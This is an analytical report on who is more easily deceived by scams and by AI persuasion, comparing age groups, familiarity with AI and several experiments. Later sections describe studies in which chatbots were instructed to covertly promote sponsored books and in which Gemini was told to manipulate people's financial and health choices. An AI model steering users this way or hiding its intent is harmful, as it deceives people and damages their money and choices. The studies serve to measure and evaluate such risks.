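$154 million ÷ 0.02 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

The first term covers reported losses under $1,000, and the second covers larger ones. People aged 60 and over accounted for about 42% of the total, or $81.5 billion. Losses of $10,000 or more make up 93% of the money in the database, but none of the nine cases had an average loss that large. The high estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a reporting rate that nobody has measured for losses that large.

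For the low estimate, the FTC assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it, and kept the 2% and 6.7% rates for smaller losses. This lowers the total to $31.3 billion, including $10.1 billion lost by older adults. The FTC calls this estimate very conservative, and it surely is, since some people who lose their savings are too ashamed to tell anyone.

Both estimates also assume that people of different ages who lose similar amounts are equally likely to report the loss and to give their age. The FTC acknowledges that the assumption about missing ages may understate older people's losses, and cites the website redesign as a reason. The choice of assumptions also changes older adults' share of the cost, which is 42% in the high estimate and 32% in the low one, because they account for more of the very large losses. So the estimates show that fraud costs far more than the official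 totals, but they are poor evidence about which age group is more vulnerable.

### What the records show about AI

The FTC sorts reports into 29 main categories, none of which concerns AI. The FBI labels complaints that mention AI, and for 2025 it published totals for two age groups. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints (14%) and reported $352 million of the $893 million in losses (39%). People under 18 filed 355 complaints and lost about $126,000.

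Older complainants lost about $112,000 on average in AI-related cases, nearly three times the average for all complaints from that age group. Investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI, accounted for 71% of all the money lost in AI-related cases, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes scammers three times as effective. "Distress" scams, in which a cloned voice may imitate a relative in trouble, accounted for a little over $5 million, a small part of the recorded losses so far, though they are perhaps the scams people most associate with AI and the elderly.

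The label depends on the complainant knowing or suspecting that AI was involved. The FBI contrasts the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall, and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. A man who has never heard of voice cloning, for example, will report that someone who sounded just like his grandson took his money, and his complaint won't get the label. If older people know less about AI, their share of AI-related complaints will be too low. A comparison by familiarity would be even less reliable than one by age, because familiarity directly affects whether a complaint gets the label.

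Scaling up the totals doesn't remove this bias. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025 and that all internet crime cost them $148 billion. Each figure is about seven times the FBI's. Multiplying both totals by the same number may account for victims who never complained, but it can't correct for those who complained without realizing that AI was involved.

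Using fraud records as evidence about AI-assisted scams requires assuming that the victims resemble those of other scams. That is plausible for a fake investment platform that has replaced its human typists with a chatbot. Manipulation by companion apps or shopping assistants would be missing from the records even if every agency asked about AI, because users seldom have reason to report it as a crime.

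## Who is deceived when everyone sees the same scam

Fraud records can't separate how often scams reach people from how easily they work. Controlled tests can, because they give everyone the same scams.

Researchers mostly use one of two designs. In a simulated phishing test, they send harmless phishing emails to people who aren't expecting them and record who opens an email, clicks the link or enters personal details. In a recognition task, participants know they are taking a test and sort real messages from fake ones.

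A simulated phishing test measures what people do on an ordinary day, when they may be busy or tired. But it sends everyone the same emails without controlling how many they read. A student who rarely checks his email will click on few of them, however gullible he is, because he has far fewer chances to be fooled than a retired teacher who reads all her mail.

In a recognition task, every participant sees every message. The task can also include genuine messages, to identify people who catch every scam only because they call everything a scam. But participants who know that some messages are fake are probably more suspicious than usual, and they have nothing to lose.

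Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, gave 182 adults both a recognition task and test emails in their own inboxes. People who did worse on the task were also more susceptible to the emails, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so one score accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other.

Neither design covers frauds that unfold over weeks. For *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026) collected 13,082 Reddit posts about scams against older people. Of the posts that recorded how the older person reacted to a warning, 68% described resistance or continued involvement. These reactions were more common in romance and investment scams than in phishing. Relatives who ask a forum for help are probably dealing with the most stubborn cases, so the true share may be lower. Still, a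 test that ends at the first click can't detect how slow people are to leave a fraud.

### Phishing emails

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues sent 60 simulated phishing emails over 30 days to each participant, aged 18 to 90. Each participant's score was the number of these actions they took at least once: opening an email, clicking on a link and submitting information. Scores rose with age. Participants also rated how suspicious 20 phishing emails and 20 safe ones looked, and older participants were worse at telling the two kinds apart.

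The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because opening an email adds to the score but isn't a mistake in itself, and older people may open more of their mail. That habit can't explain the second result, and the two together make a fairly good case that the older people in this sample were easier to fool. The age difference remained after the analysis accounted for education, income and knowledge of computer terms and symbols. But the average score on the computer knowledge test was 95%, so the test may have missed differences in familiarity that matter.

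The effect of age was strongest among people who had both weaker working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. All participants were healthy, and those over 55 had passed a cognitive screening test. Some of the age difference may therefore come from changes in the brain rather than from unfamiliarity with technology.

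According to the same paper, earlier simulated phishing tests consistently found older people more vulnerable, while laboratory results were mixed. In one recognition task, older people detected more of the phishing emails, and in another experiment, young adults were more likely to give sensitive information to fake websites.

The 2021 review *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* lists a 2019 experiment with 985 participants in which susceptibility fell with age. It also lists several studies that found no age difference, but three of them had only 21, 22 and 42 participants, too few to detect any but a very large difference. *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a phishing study of university students, reports that most earlier work found no effect of age, but adds that any effect is hard to detect because studies often use student samples.

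The same study describes an exception. Sheng and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 25 were more susceptible to phishing than older adults, but differences in training, risk-taking, education and technical expertise largely explained the gap. This supports the idea that knowledge protects people.

Bouma-Sims, Klucinec and colleagues (2025), in *The Kids Are All Right*, note that the experiments that found younger victims tend to be earlier studies, while several recent ones, including the 2019 field experiment *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, found older victims. One possible reason is that older people who were online fifteen years ago tended to be keen computer users, whereas most older people are online now. This is a guess, and the experiment with 985 participants doesn't fit it.

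Growing up with phones and computers doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from scams. Bouma-Sims and colleagues describe an experiment in which 83 English children aged 12 to 17 classified only 59% of emails correctly, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

### Job offers and free game currency

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) tested whether AI help makes people better at recognizing scams in messaging apps. The 78 participants read two sets of eight conversations and judged whether one of the speakers in each conversation was a scammer. Four conversations in the first set were scams. Without AI help, only 64% of participants recognized the fake job offer, while at least 94% recognized each of the other three.

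The paper reports that people under 25 were about 22 percentage points less likely to recognize the fake job offer than people aged 25 to 44. The table lists this and the paper's other age comparisons, all adjusted for AI help, education, gender and scientific or technical background.

| Difference in accuracy from people aged 25–44 (percentage points) | Under 25, first set | Under 25, second set | Over 44, first set | Over 44, second set |
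|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | −22 | −8 | −8 | +3 |
| Authority (someone posing as an official) | −3 | +4 | +2 | +7 |
| Investment | +7 | +7 | +2 | +9 |
| Romance | +13 | −9 | +10 | +2 |

None of these 16 differences meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and only the 22-point gap meets a looser 10% threshold. One or two results that strong would probably turn up by chance even if age made no difference. The margin of error for the gap runs from young people doing about 49 points worse to 4 points better. Young people may well be worse at spotting fake job offers, but this study is only weak evidence of that.

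Bouma-Sims and colleagues ran a larger experiment with scams likely to appeal to young people. They asked 85 American teenagers and 205 adults from a crowd-working platform to advise an imaginary friend who wanted either free Robux, the currency of the game Roblox, or free access to the music service Spotify Premium. Participants picked from a list of search results, watched one scam video and one video about a genuine offer, and then saw the websites the videos led to. The scam sites promised a reward for tasks such as filling in surveys, but never delivered it.

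About 84% of the participants who rated the scam videos called them fraudulent, and 9% called them legitimate. Teenagers did not do significantly better or worse than adults, but only 55 teenagers answered this question, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Participants were also very suspicious, since 36% called the genuine offer fraudulent. People outside a study may be less careful.

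Teenagers and adults differed much more in exposure. In the Roblox group, 39% of teenagers had searched for free Robux or something similar, compared with 6% of adults. Teenagers may therefore still fall for these scams more often in everyday life.

### AI-written emails, cloned voices and false news

Results from older tests may not carry over to phishing emails written by AI. Carrier Management (2025) reports a test by Reuters and the researcher Fred Heiding in which about 11% of 108 American seniors clicked on AI-written phishing emails. Five of the nine emails drew clicks. The test had no younger group, so it doesn't show whether older people are easier to fool. The seniors had also agreed to take part, which may have made them more careful than usual.

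In an earlier study led by Heiding, AI-written phishing emails fooled university students about as well as human-written ones. AI-written phishing can therefore work on both young and old people, but finding out which group is more susceptible would require sending both the same emails.

The evidence on cloned voices is thinner. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with 37 residents aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility. Most participants were familiar with cloned-voice scams. Some couldn't believe they would fall for one, while others feared they couldn't tell a real caller from a fake one.

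Most of their defences didn't depend on telling a cloned voice from a real one. Many had agreed on a code word with their families or planned to call another relative to check. When one caller claimed to be a participant's grandson, she replied that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. Her question took no technical skill, but this kind of check only works if the person becomes suspicious. Focus groups can't show how often that happens, or whether younger people would do better. Testing this would require people of different ages to listen to real and cloned voices, preferably of people they know.

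Older people may also be more inclined to believe false news, according to earlier research cited by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues. But a trusting reader may believe more true stories as well as more false ones, so believing more false news doesn't necessarily mean being worse at telling the two apart. Readers of a false news story also usually aren't asked for a password or a bank transfer, so people who judge headlines well may still fall for a scam.

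### Time online, knowledge and confidence

Some experiments used more direct measures of familiarity than age. In Bouma-Sims and colleagues' study, 90% of people who spent more than four hours a day on digital entertainment recognized the scam, compared with 77% of those who spent less. Gender may explain part of this difference, because men reported more screen time and also identified more scams. When men and women were analyzed separately, screen time was linked to recognizing the scam only among women.

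Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018), in *Phishing in an Academic Community*, sent simulated phishing emails to students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Each email either claimed to bill the student, offered a prize, or threatened to cancel an account. Students who spent more time on a computer were less susceptible, as were those with cybersecurity training.

The review *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which people who made online transactions more often were worse at detecting phishing. This may be because someone who buys things online every week expects emails about payments and deliveries, so a fake one doesn't stand out. Time online may help people recognize strange messages but also make certain fake ones seem normal.

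People who feel competent may not be any safer. In the Maryland experiment, students who said they understood what phishing was were more susceptible than those who were only aware of it, and students who knew nothing about it were the least susceptible. Overconfidence may explain this, but if students described their knowledge after the test, some may have learned what phishing was by falling for it. Trained students in the same experiment also did better, so it is unlikely that knowledge itself does harm.

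Tan and colleagues also suggest that young people are overconfident, because participants under 25 were much less likely to find the AI help useful for job scams. But the paper's standard errors imply that only one person under 25 received that help.

Training can help older adults recognize fraud, at least for a while. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 144 older adults in China into four groups. One group chatted with a language model that played a scammer, another advised a model that played a victim, a third watched a simulated scam conversation, and the fourth only read about fraud. The first two groups became better at identifying signs of fraud than the group that only read. But at a later follow-up the groups no longer differed, either because the benefit had faded or because the others had caught up.

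### Whether scams work best on the people they suit

Perhaps neither young nor old people are easier to fool in general, and each group falls for scams that suit its circumstances. Fake job offers would then work best on the young, and calls from someone posing as an official or a grandchild in trouble on the old. This could explain why the experiments disagree, since the result would depend on which scams the researchers chose.

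The best support comes from a 2019 simulated phishing test by Lin and colleagues, which *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* summarizes. The 158 participants were in two groups, with average ages of 22 and 62. The older group was most susceptible to emails that relied on reciprocation, the feeling that one should return a favour, while the younger group was most susceptible to scarcity, as when an offer is about to run out. The test compared persuasion techniques rather than life circumstances, but its results show that the content of an email can matter differently at different ages.

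Other results fit the idea less well. In Tan and colleagues' study, people over 44 were no worse than those aged 25 to 44 at recognizing authority scams, but nearly everyone recognized these scams, which left little room for a difference. The link Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found with working memory also suggests that general mental abilities matter, whatever the subject of the email.

The Roblox scam did not fool teenagers significantly more often than adults, although 77% of the teenagers had played the game, compared with 27% of the adults. In Bouma-Sims and colleagues' experiment as a whole, people who had played Roblox more often were more cautious. Of those who had played more than five times, 45.5% advised their friend not to click on any of the search results, compared with 17% of those who had played less. The more experienced players may have learned how such offers usually end.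 But experience with something similar can also mislead people. One adult recommended following a scam site's instructions because they used paid survey sites themselves.

So the evidence that people encounter more of the scams that suit them is stronger than the evidence that they are easier to fool with those scams. Recognition tasks are a poor test of whether people are easier to fool, because a scam may work on someone who badly wants the offer to be real, and participants who advise an imaginary friend don't need the money or the job themselves. A more convincing experiment would send simulated job offers to unemployed and employed people of different ages. If unemployed people of 25 and 60 responded equally often, and more often than people with jobs, then need would matter more than age.

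## Who changes their mind when an AI argues with them

Tests with scam messages are weak evidence about chatbots because chatbots can argue with people and explain their recommendations. Two experiments published in 2026 tested this kind of influence on people of different ages, and their results seem to conflict. In Japan, older people gave in to an AI's arguments somewhat more often than students did. In the United States, the youngest participants were the worst at telling an AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

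### Moral dilemmas in Kobe

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave two moral dilemmas to 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). They then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud, and rated the sacrifice again.

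| Share who switched sides | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |

The older group switched more often in both dilemmas, but the overall age difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .08). Counting switches is also a crude measure, because it includes a move from 3 to 4 but not a larger move from 6 to 4. Tamura and colleagues also compared how far the ratings moved, and found that the older group moved significantly more in the switch dilemma but not in the footbridge dilemma. They did not preregister their hypotheses and call the tests exploratory. The evidence for an age difference is therefore fairly good in the switch dilemma and weak in the footbridge dilemma.

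The experiment also can't show how much of the change was due to the AI, because it had no comparison group that read the same arguments from a human author or rated the dilemmas twice without reading an argument in between. The experimenter reminded each participant of their first answer before playing the video, and some may have taken the reminder as a hint to reconsider.

Older people may have changed sides more often in the switch dilemma because the AI's argument was more likely to fit their values. Most participants approved of diverting the trolley, so most of them saw the case against it, which often appealed to moral rules rather than to the number of lives saved. Tamura and colleagues cite earlier research in which older adults gave such rules more weight. Neither dilemma has a correct answer, so changing sides was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT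 for logical arguments without emotional appeals, so the experiment tested persuasion more than manipulation.

Declining mental ability doesn't neatly explain the age difference either. All participants took an intelligence test, and in the footbridge dilemma, people who scored 15 points lower had roughly two and a half times the odds of changing their minds, with age and several other factors held constant. But in the switch dilemma, where the age difference was larger, the scores made no detectable difference. The scores are also relative to others of the same age, so a 75-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same score may still differ a lot in mental speed and memory.

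### Right and wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether people notice when an AI defends a wrong answer. They recruited 205 people from an American university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-working platform. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, each with an answer and an explanation written by a language model. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had instructed the model to defend them persuasively, for instance by citing a textbook or statistics. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

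The main measure is how much less a group trusts wrong answers than right ones, on average. A larger gap means better discernment. For example, someone who gives right answers a 6 and wrong answers a 3 can tell them apart better than someone who gives every answer a 5, which shows no discernment.

| Age | Participants | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
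| 18–24 | 84 | 4.63 | 4.49 | 0.14 |
| 25–34 | 39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 0.51 |
| 35–44 | 30 | 4.57 | 4.09 | 0.48 |
| 45–54 | 25 | 5.09 | 4.49 | 0.60 |
| 55–64 | 22 | 5.32 | 4.75 | 0.57 |
| 65 and over | 5 | 4.94 | 3.87 | 1.07 |

People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. In every age group from 25 to 64, trust was about half a point lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The large drop among the oldest participants comes from only five people. Fan, Zhang and Yuan report it as highly significant, but their analysis treats the 190 ratings from those five people as if each came from a different person.

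People aged 55 to 64 were much better than the youngest group at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also trusted the wrong answers more than that group did, because they gave higher ratings overall. Their discernment would help them with an assistant that is usually right, but the less trusting 18-year-old might be safer with a fraudster's chatbot that gives only bad advice.

Participants also said what they based each rating on. When they relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers (4.53) about as much as right ones (4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted wrong answers (4.47) less than right ones (5.76). Older participants used their own knowledge more often, so they may have done better largely because they knew more of the answers. On the hardest questions, participants as a whole trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

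Education could also explain part of the age difference. The drop was 0.26 among people with only a high school diploma and 0.19 among those with some college or an associate degree, compared with almost 0.6 among those with a bachelor's or master's degree. Many of the youngest participants were presumably students who had not finished a degree. Fan, Zhang and Yuan analysed age and education separately, so their results don't show which of the two matters.

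### Why the two results differ

The two experiments measured different things. Participants in Kobe gave their own judgement first, and researchers recorded whether they abandoned it. The American participants only rated how much they trusted the AI's answer. Their questions had correct answers, so knowledge could help them, but it is hard to see what knowledge would settle a trolley dilemma. A retired nurse might reject a false medical claim and still be persuaded by a clever argument about a moral puzzle she had never considered.

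The experiments also compared different age groups. The older participants in Kobe were all at least 65, while the American results mostly contrast people under 25 with people aged 25 to 64. The American experiment had only five participants over 64, so it provides little evidence against the Japanese results for older people.

Recruitment probably widened the gap. The older participants in Kobe came from a pool originally drawn at random from a register of residents, although all had already taken part in studies of ageing. Many of the older Americans probably came from Mechanical Turk, where the study accepted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks. A 60-year-old who has completed 500 online tasks may have more in common with a student than with most people in their seventies.

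The experiments also used different AI systems, both now old. Tamura and colleagues used arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the autumn of 2024, and the American experiment used Llama 3.3, an open model from the same year. Neither experiment included a conversation, so the AI could not answer a participant's objections. Current chatbots would probably persuade more people of every age, but we don't know whether the age difference would grow or shrink.

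### Using AI and understanding it

In Kobe, 84% of the younger participants had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older ones, so comparing the two age groups is close to comparing users with non-users. The older participants may have switched sides more often because of their age, or because ChatGPT was new to them and seemed authoritative.

Tamura and colleagues tried to separate the effects of age and prior use by including both in one analysis. In the switch dilemma, older people still had about 4.6 times the odds of switching, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 15. Prior use did not predict switching in either dilemma. That seems to favour age, but the analysis can distinguish age from prior use only through 18 people, the nine students who had never used a language model and the nine older people who had.

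The estimate for prior use is correspondingly imprecise. In the switch dilemma, the data are compatible with prior use cutting the odds of switching by more than half or quadrupling them. The question about prior use was also yes-or-no, so someone who had tried ChatGPT once counted the same as someone who used it every day.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan asked for more detail about familiarity with AI, but their data hardly support their conclusion that people with little or no familiarity are especially vulnerable. The group "not familiar at all" gave only 38 ratings, about as many as one participant would produce. Among the larger groups, people who were "slightly familiar" with AI showed the best discernment, with a drop in trust of 0.66, compared with 0.35 for those who were "moderately" or "very" familiar. However, the number of ratings implies that only about 16 people were slightly familiar,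 so this is weak evidence that familiarity does harm.

AI literacy might protect people even if frequent use doesn't. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching people how language models work makes them harder to persuade. They built LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which participants play a language model in training. Players first predict the next word of a text, then learn to answer questions by imitating example answers, and finally choose between two acceptable replies based on which earns the higher reward. Each choice raises or lowers their score. Some examples cover manipulation. In one, players produce a persuasive message about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

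The 274 participants, recruited through the crowd-working platform Prolific, either played LLMimic or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then met a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, in one of three situations:

- The chatbot asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children.
- The chatbot tried to get money out of the participant by any means, without naming a cause.
- The chatbot helped the participant book a hotel in New York and presented certain hotels as "Featured".

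Fan, Ge and colleagues counted participants as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so the share of people persuaded falls by less than 42%. If the chatbot persuaded half of the untrained participants, it would persuade about 37% of the trained ones. The margin of error runs from about a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds, so the true effect could be very small.

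Participants who had used AI more often before the experiment weren't clearly easier or harder to persuade, and neither were those with more technical expertise. But nearly three quarters of the participants used generative AI more than once a week, and only two had never used it. The experiment therefore compares frequent users with somewhat less frequent ones, and can't show how either group differs from people who have never used a chatbot.

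It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did, but people who gave themselves higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Perhaps people judge their own understanding badly. Or the tutorial may have worked as a warning, since it showed people that AI can manipulate them just before they talked to a chatbot that tried to. If so, the effect may wear off. The experiment had no follow-up, and when Deng and colleagues trained older adults in China to recognize fraud, the trained and untrained groups no longer differed at a later test.

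The tutorial also seems to have made people more resistant to requests generally. Fewer trained participants agreed to pay the chatbot that asked for money without naming a cause, but fewer also donated to Save the Children. Refusing every request protects people from fraud but also makes them miss good advice. There were hints that trained participants were more discerning, since they rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than untrained participants did, and those who agreed to pay the chatbot with no cause promised less on average than their untrained counterparts ($43 compared with $61). But the second comparison involves few people, and participants knew that all the payments were imaginary. The experiment also cannot show whether such training suits older or younger people better, because only nine participants were under 25 and twelve were 65 or over.

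People who did more negotiating, selling or marketing at work were easier to persuade. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of how much they did this work went with about 22% higher odds of being persuaded. They may have been more willing to play along with a sales pitch, or more confident that they could see through one. Being able to name the classic persuasion strategies made no clear difference.

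### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence that an AI can steer people who already use AI heavily. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

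| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% |

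Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference until researchers told the chatbot to promote certain books. A warning and labels reduced its success by only about six percentage points, which could be due to chance, and most people who saw them still reported no bias. A chatbot told to hide its intentions steered fewer people, but still far more than the search page did. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

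How the chatbots did this may help explain why so few people noticed. They praised the sponsored books, but they also raised doubts about the other books or described them in a few flat words. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this. Salvi and colleagues did not control which tactics the chatbots used, so this doesn't prove that playing down the other books influenced people's choices. But a user who has learned to distrust a chatbot's praise could easily miss that it is playing down the alternatives.

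Salvi and colleagues recorded participants' ages and how often they used AI assistants, but they report results only by experimental group and by model, and they leave the effect of AI literacy to future research. Their figures still limit how much frequent use could have protected people. About three quarters of the participants used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Even if every less frequent user who met the openly promoting chatbot chose a sponsored book, about 48% of the frequent users must also have chosen one to bring the total to 61.2%. By similar reasoning, no more than 30% of the frequent users who were given the search page can have chosen one. The chatbot must therefore have raised the rate among frequent users by at least 18 points, and very likely by much more.

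This calculation assumes that each experimental group had about the same mix of users, which random assignment makes likely. It shows that people who regularly use AI can still be steered by it, but not whether people who have never used AI are even easier to steer.

A breakdown by age or AI use would have been largely inconclusive because the groups are small. The sample included 129 people aged 65 or over, or about 26 for each row of the table. The estimated effect of the promoting chatbot on that age group would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. The estimate for the 90 people who had never used an AI assistant would be even less precise. Finding no significant difference between old and young, or between users and non-users, would therefore be compatible with a large difference in either direction.

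Participants also had little to lose from a bad choice. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of their book, those who had used the promoting chatbot kept the book about as often as those who had used the search page. Most of those who kept it made the same choice after learning about the sponsorship. People might examine a chatbot's advice about a mortgage more carefully, and those who know more about finance might then have an advantage that didn't show up here.

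### Trust and confidence

The Kobe and LLMimic studies found no clear evidence that people who trust AI are easier for it to persuade. In Kobe, general trust in AI did not predict who switched sides, and the younger and older groups trusted it about equally. In the LLMimic experiment, people who trusted AI more beforehand were slightly more likely to give in to the chatbot, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

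Fan, Zhang and Yuan did find that people who trusted AI more also put more trust in its wrong answers. Those who said they somewhat trusted AI rated its wrong answers 4.80 on average, compared with 3.86 among those who somewhat distrusted it, and were also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the experiment measured trust in the answers with a rating too, so the link may partly reflect people giving similar answers to similar questions. The ratings also don't show whether people would have acted on the wrong answers.

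Confidence in one's own judgement was a better predictor in Kobe. People who were less sure of their first answer to the switch dilemma were more likely to change it, and in both dilemmas, people who found the question difficult were more likely to change their answer. But low confidence can't explain the age difference, because the older participants were more confident than the students and still changed their answers more often. The difference in confidence may even have hidden part of the age difference, because older people's odds of changing their answer to the switch dilemma were about twice the students' before the statistical adjustments and 4.6 times the students' afterwards.

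If confidence matters this much, the results may not carry over to politics, the subject of much earlier research on AI persuasion. Few people have long-held positions on trolley problems or strong preferences between e-books, but many older people have voted the same way for decades. They might be harder to persuade on immigration or taxes than first-time voters, even if older people changed their minds more readily in Kobe. Testing this would require a political experiment that includes enough people over 65, some of whom have never used a chatbot, and measures how firmly each participant holds their opinion at the start.

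## Who takes part in persuasion evaluations, and who is missing

The crowd-workers who take part in most tests of AI persuasion tend to be younger than the general public and more comfortable with technology, so even a test on thousands of them may reveal little about how the same AI would affect a 75-year-old who rarely goes online.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. All 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

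### The Google DeepMind experiments

In the finance experiments, participants believed they were trying out an AI investment platform. They first divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one of the funds. The others discussed the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing that it had instructions to promote one fund. Gemini was also instructed to use manipulative techniques with half of these people. With the rest, it was instructed not to deceive anyone or make things up, and its instructions contained nothing about manipulative techniques.

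Participants then divided the sum again. Finally, they received an extra dollar (or a similar amount in pounds or rupees), which they could keep or invest in the mix of funds they had just chosen. The researchers told them that the invested money might double or halve. In the policy experiments, participants could give up part of their bonus to support a campaign group, and in the health experiments they could exchange it for a trial of a food supplement. The funds, groups and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

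After talking to the Gemini that had manipulative instructions, 713 of 1,144 people invested at least some of the extra money and 431 kept it all. After reading the cards, 531 of 1,020 invested and 489 didn't. The odds ratio compares the two groups:

(713 ÷ 431) ÷ (531 ÷ 489) ≈ 1.654 ÷ 1.086 ≈ 1.52

The odds of investing were 52% higher after the conversation, with a margin of error from 28% to 81%. The share of people who invested rose by less, from 52% to 62%. Participants invested in whatever mix they had chosen, so this measure apparently also counts people who rejected Gemini's advice and invested anyway. The share of people who switched to the side that Gemini or the cards favoured is a more direct measure of steering.

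| Subject | Switched sides after cards | Switched sides after Gemini | Gave up or risked money after cards | Gave up or risked money after Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The Gemini columns cover only the conversations with manipulative instructions, and the switching columns cover only people who started on the opposite side. Gemini changed more minds than the cards did in all three subjects, but the difference in what people did with their money was statistically significant only in finance. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and its total effect could be larger.

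Manipulative techniques did not clearly make Gemini more persuasive. In the policy experiments, an AI judge found such techniques in 30% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to use them and in 9% when it wasn't, yet people changed their minds about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind, perhaps because Gemini used them more on people who were already resisting. Developers therefore can't measure how persuasive a model is by counting its manipulative remarks.

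### Do the results apply to anyone else?

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results for one subject or country may not hold for another. Gemini's advantage over the cards was large in finance but small in health, so testing either subject alone would have been misleading. The difference arose partly because the cards worked better in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health.

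The country comparisons show that people in India behaved differently in these experiments, but not that Gemini had a stronger or weaker effect on them. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons, while American and British participants differed in only five of twelve. These comparisons combine the people who talked to Gemini with those who read the cards. Suppose that 10% of British participants donate after reading the cards and 15% after talking to Gemini, while in India the figures are 30% and 35%. The combined rates would be very different, even though Gemini adds five points in both countries.

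Participants may also differ from other people in their own country. One of the Indian experiments was about whether the government should replace farm subsidies with cash payments. Indian crowd-workers may have less in common with the farmers who receive those subsidies than with crowd-workers in Britain.

The study collected data relevant to digital familiarity by asking participants about their AI literacy, such as whether they could recognize AI in the products they use. But the paper reports no results by AI literacy or by age. The researchers aim to release their data, which may allow others to make these comparisons. A comparison by AI literacy would be weakened by the timing of the questions, because participants answered them after the experiment, and talking with a persuasive chatbot may have changed how well they thought they understood AI. Akbulut and colleagues leave the manipulation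 of vulnerable groups to future work.

### How other tests recruit

Companies also use crowd-workers when deciding whether to release a model. Google recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Some talked to a Gemini model that had been instructed to persuade them, and the others read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the new model had not reached the company's threshold for harmful manipulation.

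A test with 610 participants can detect only fairly large differences. Even if 421 people, the total who talked to an AI, had talked to each model, the margin of error for the difference between the two models would be about seven percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome. If 5% of participants were over 65, the test included about 30 people of that age.

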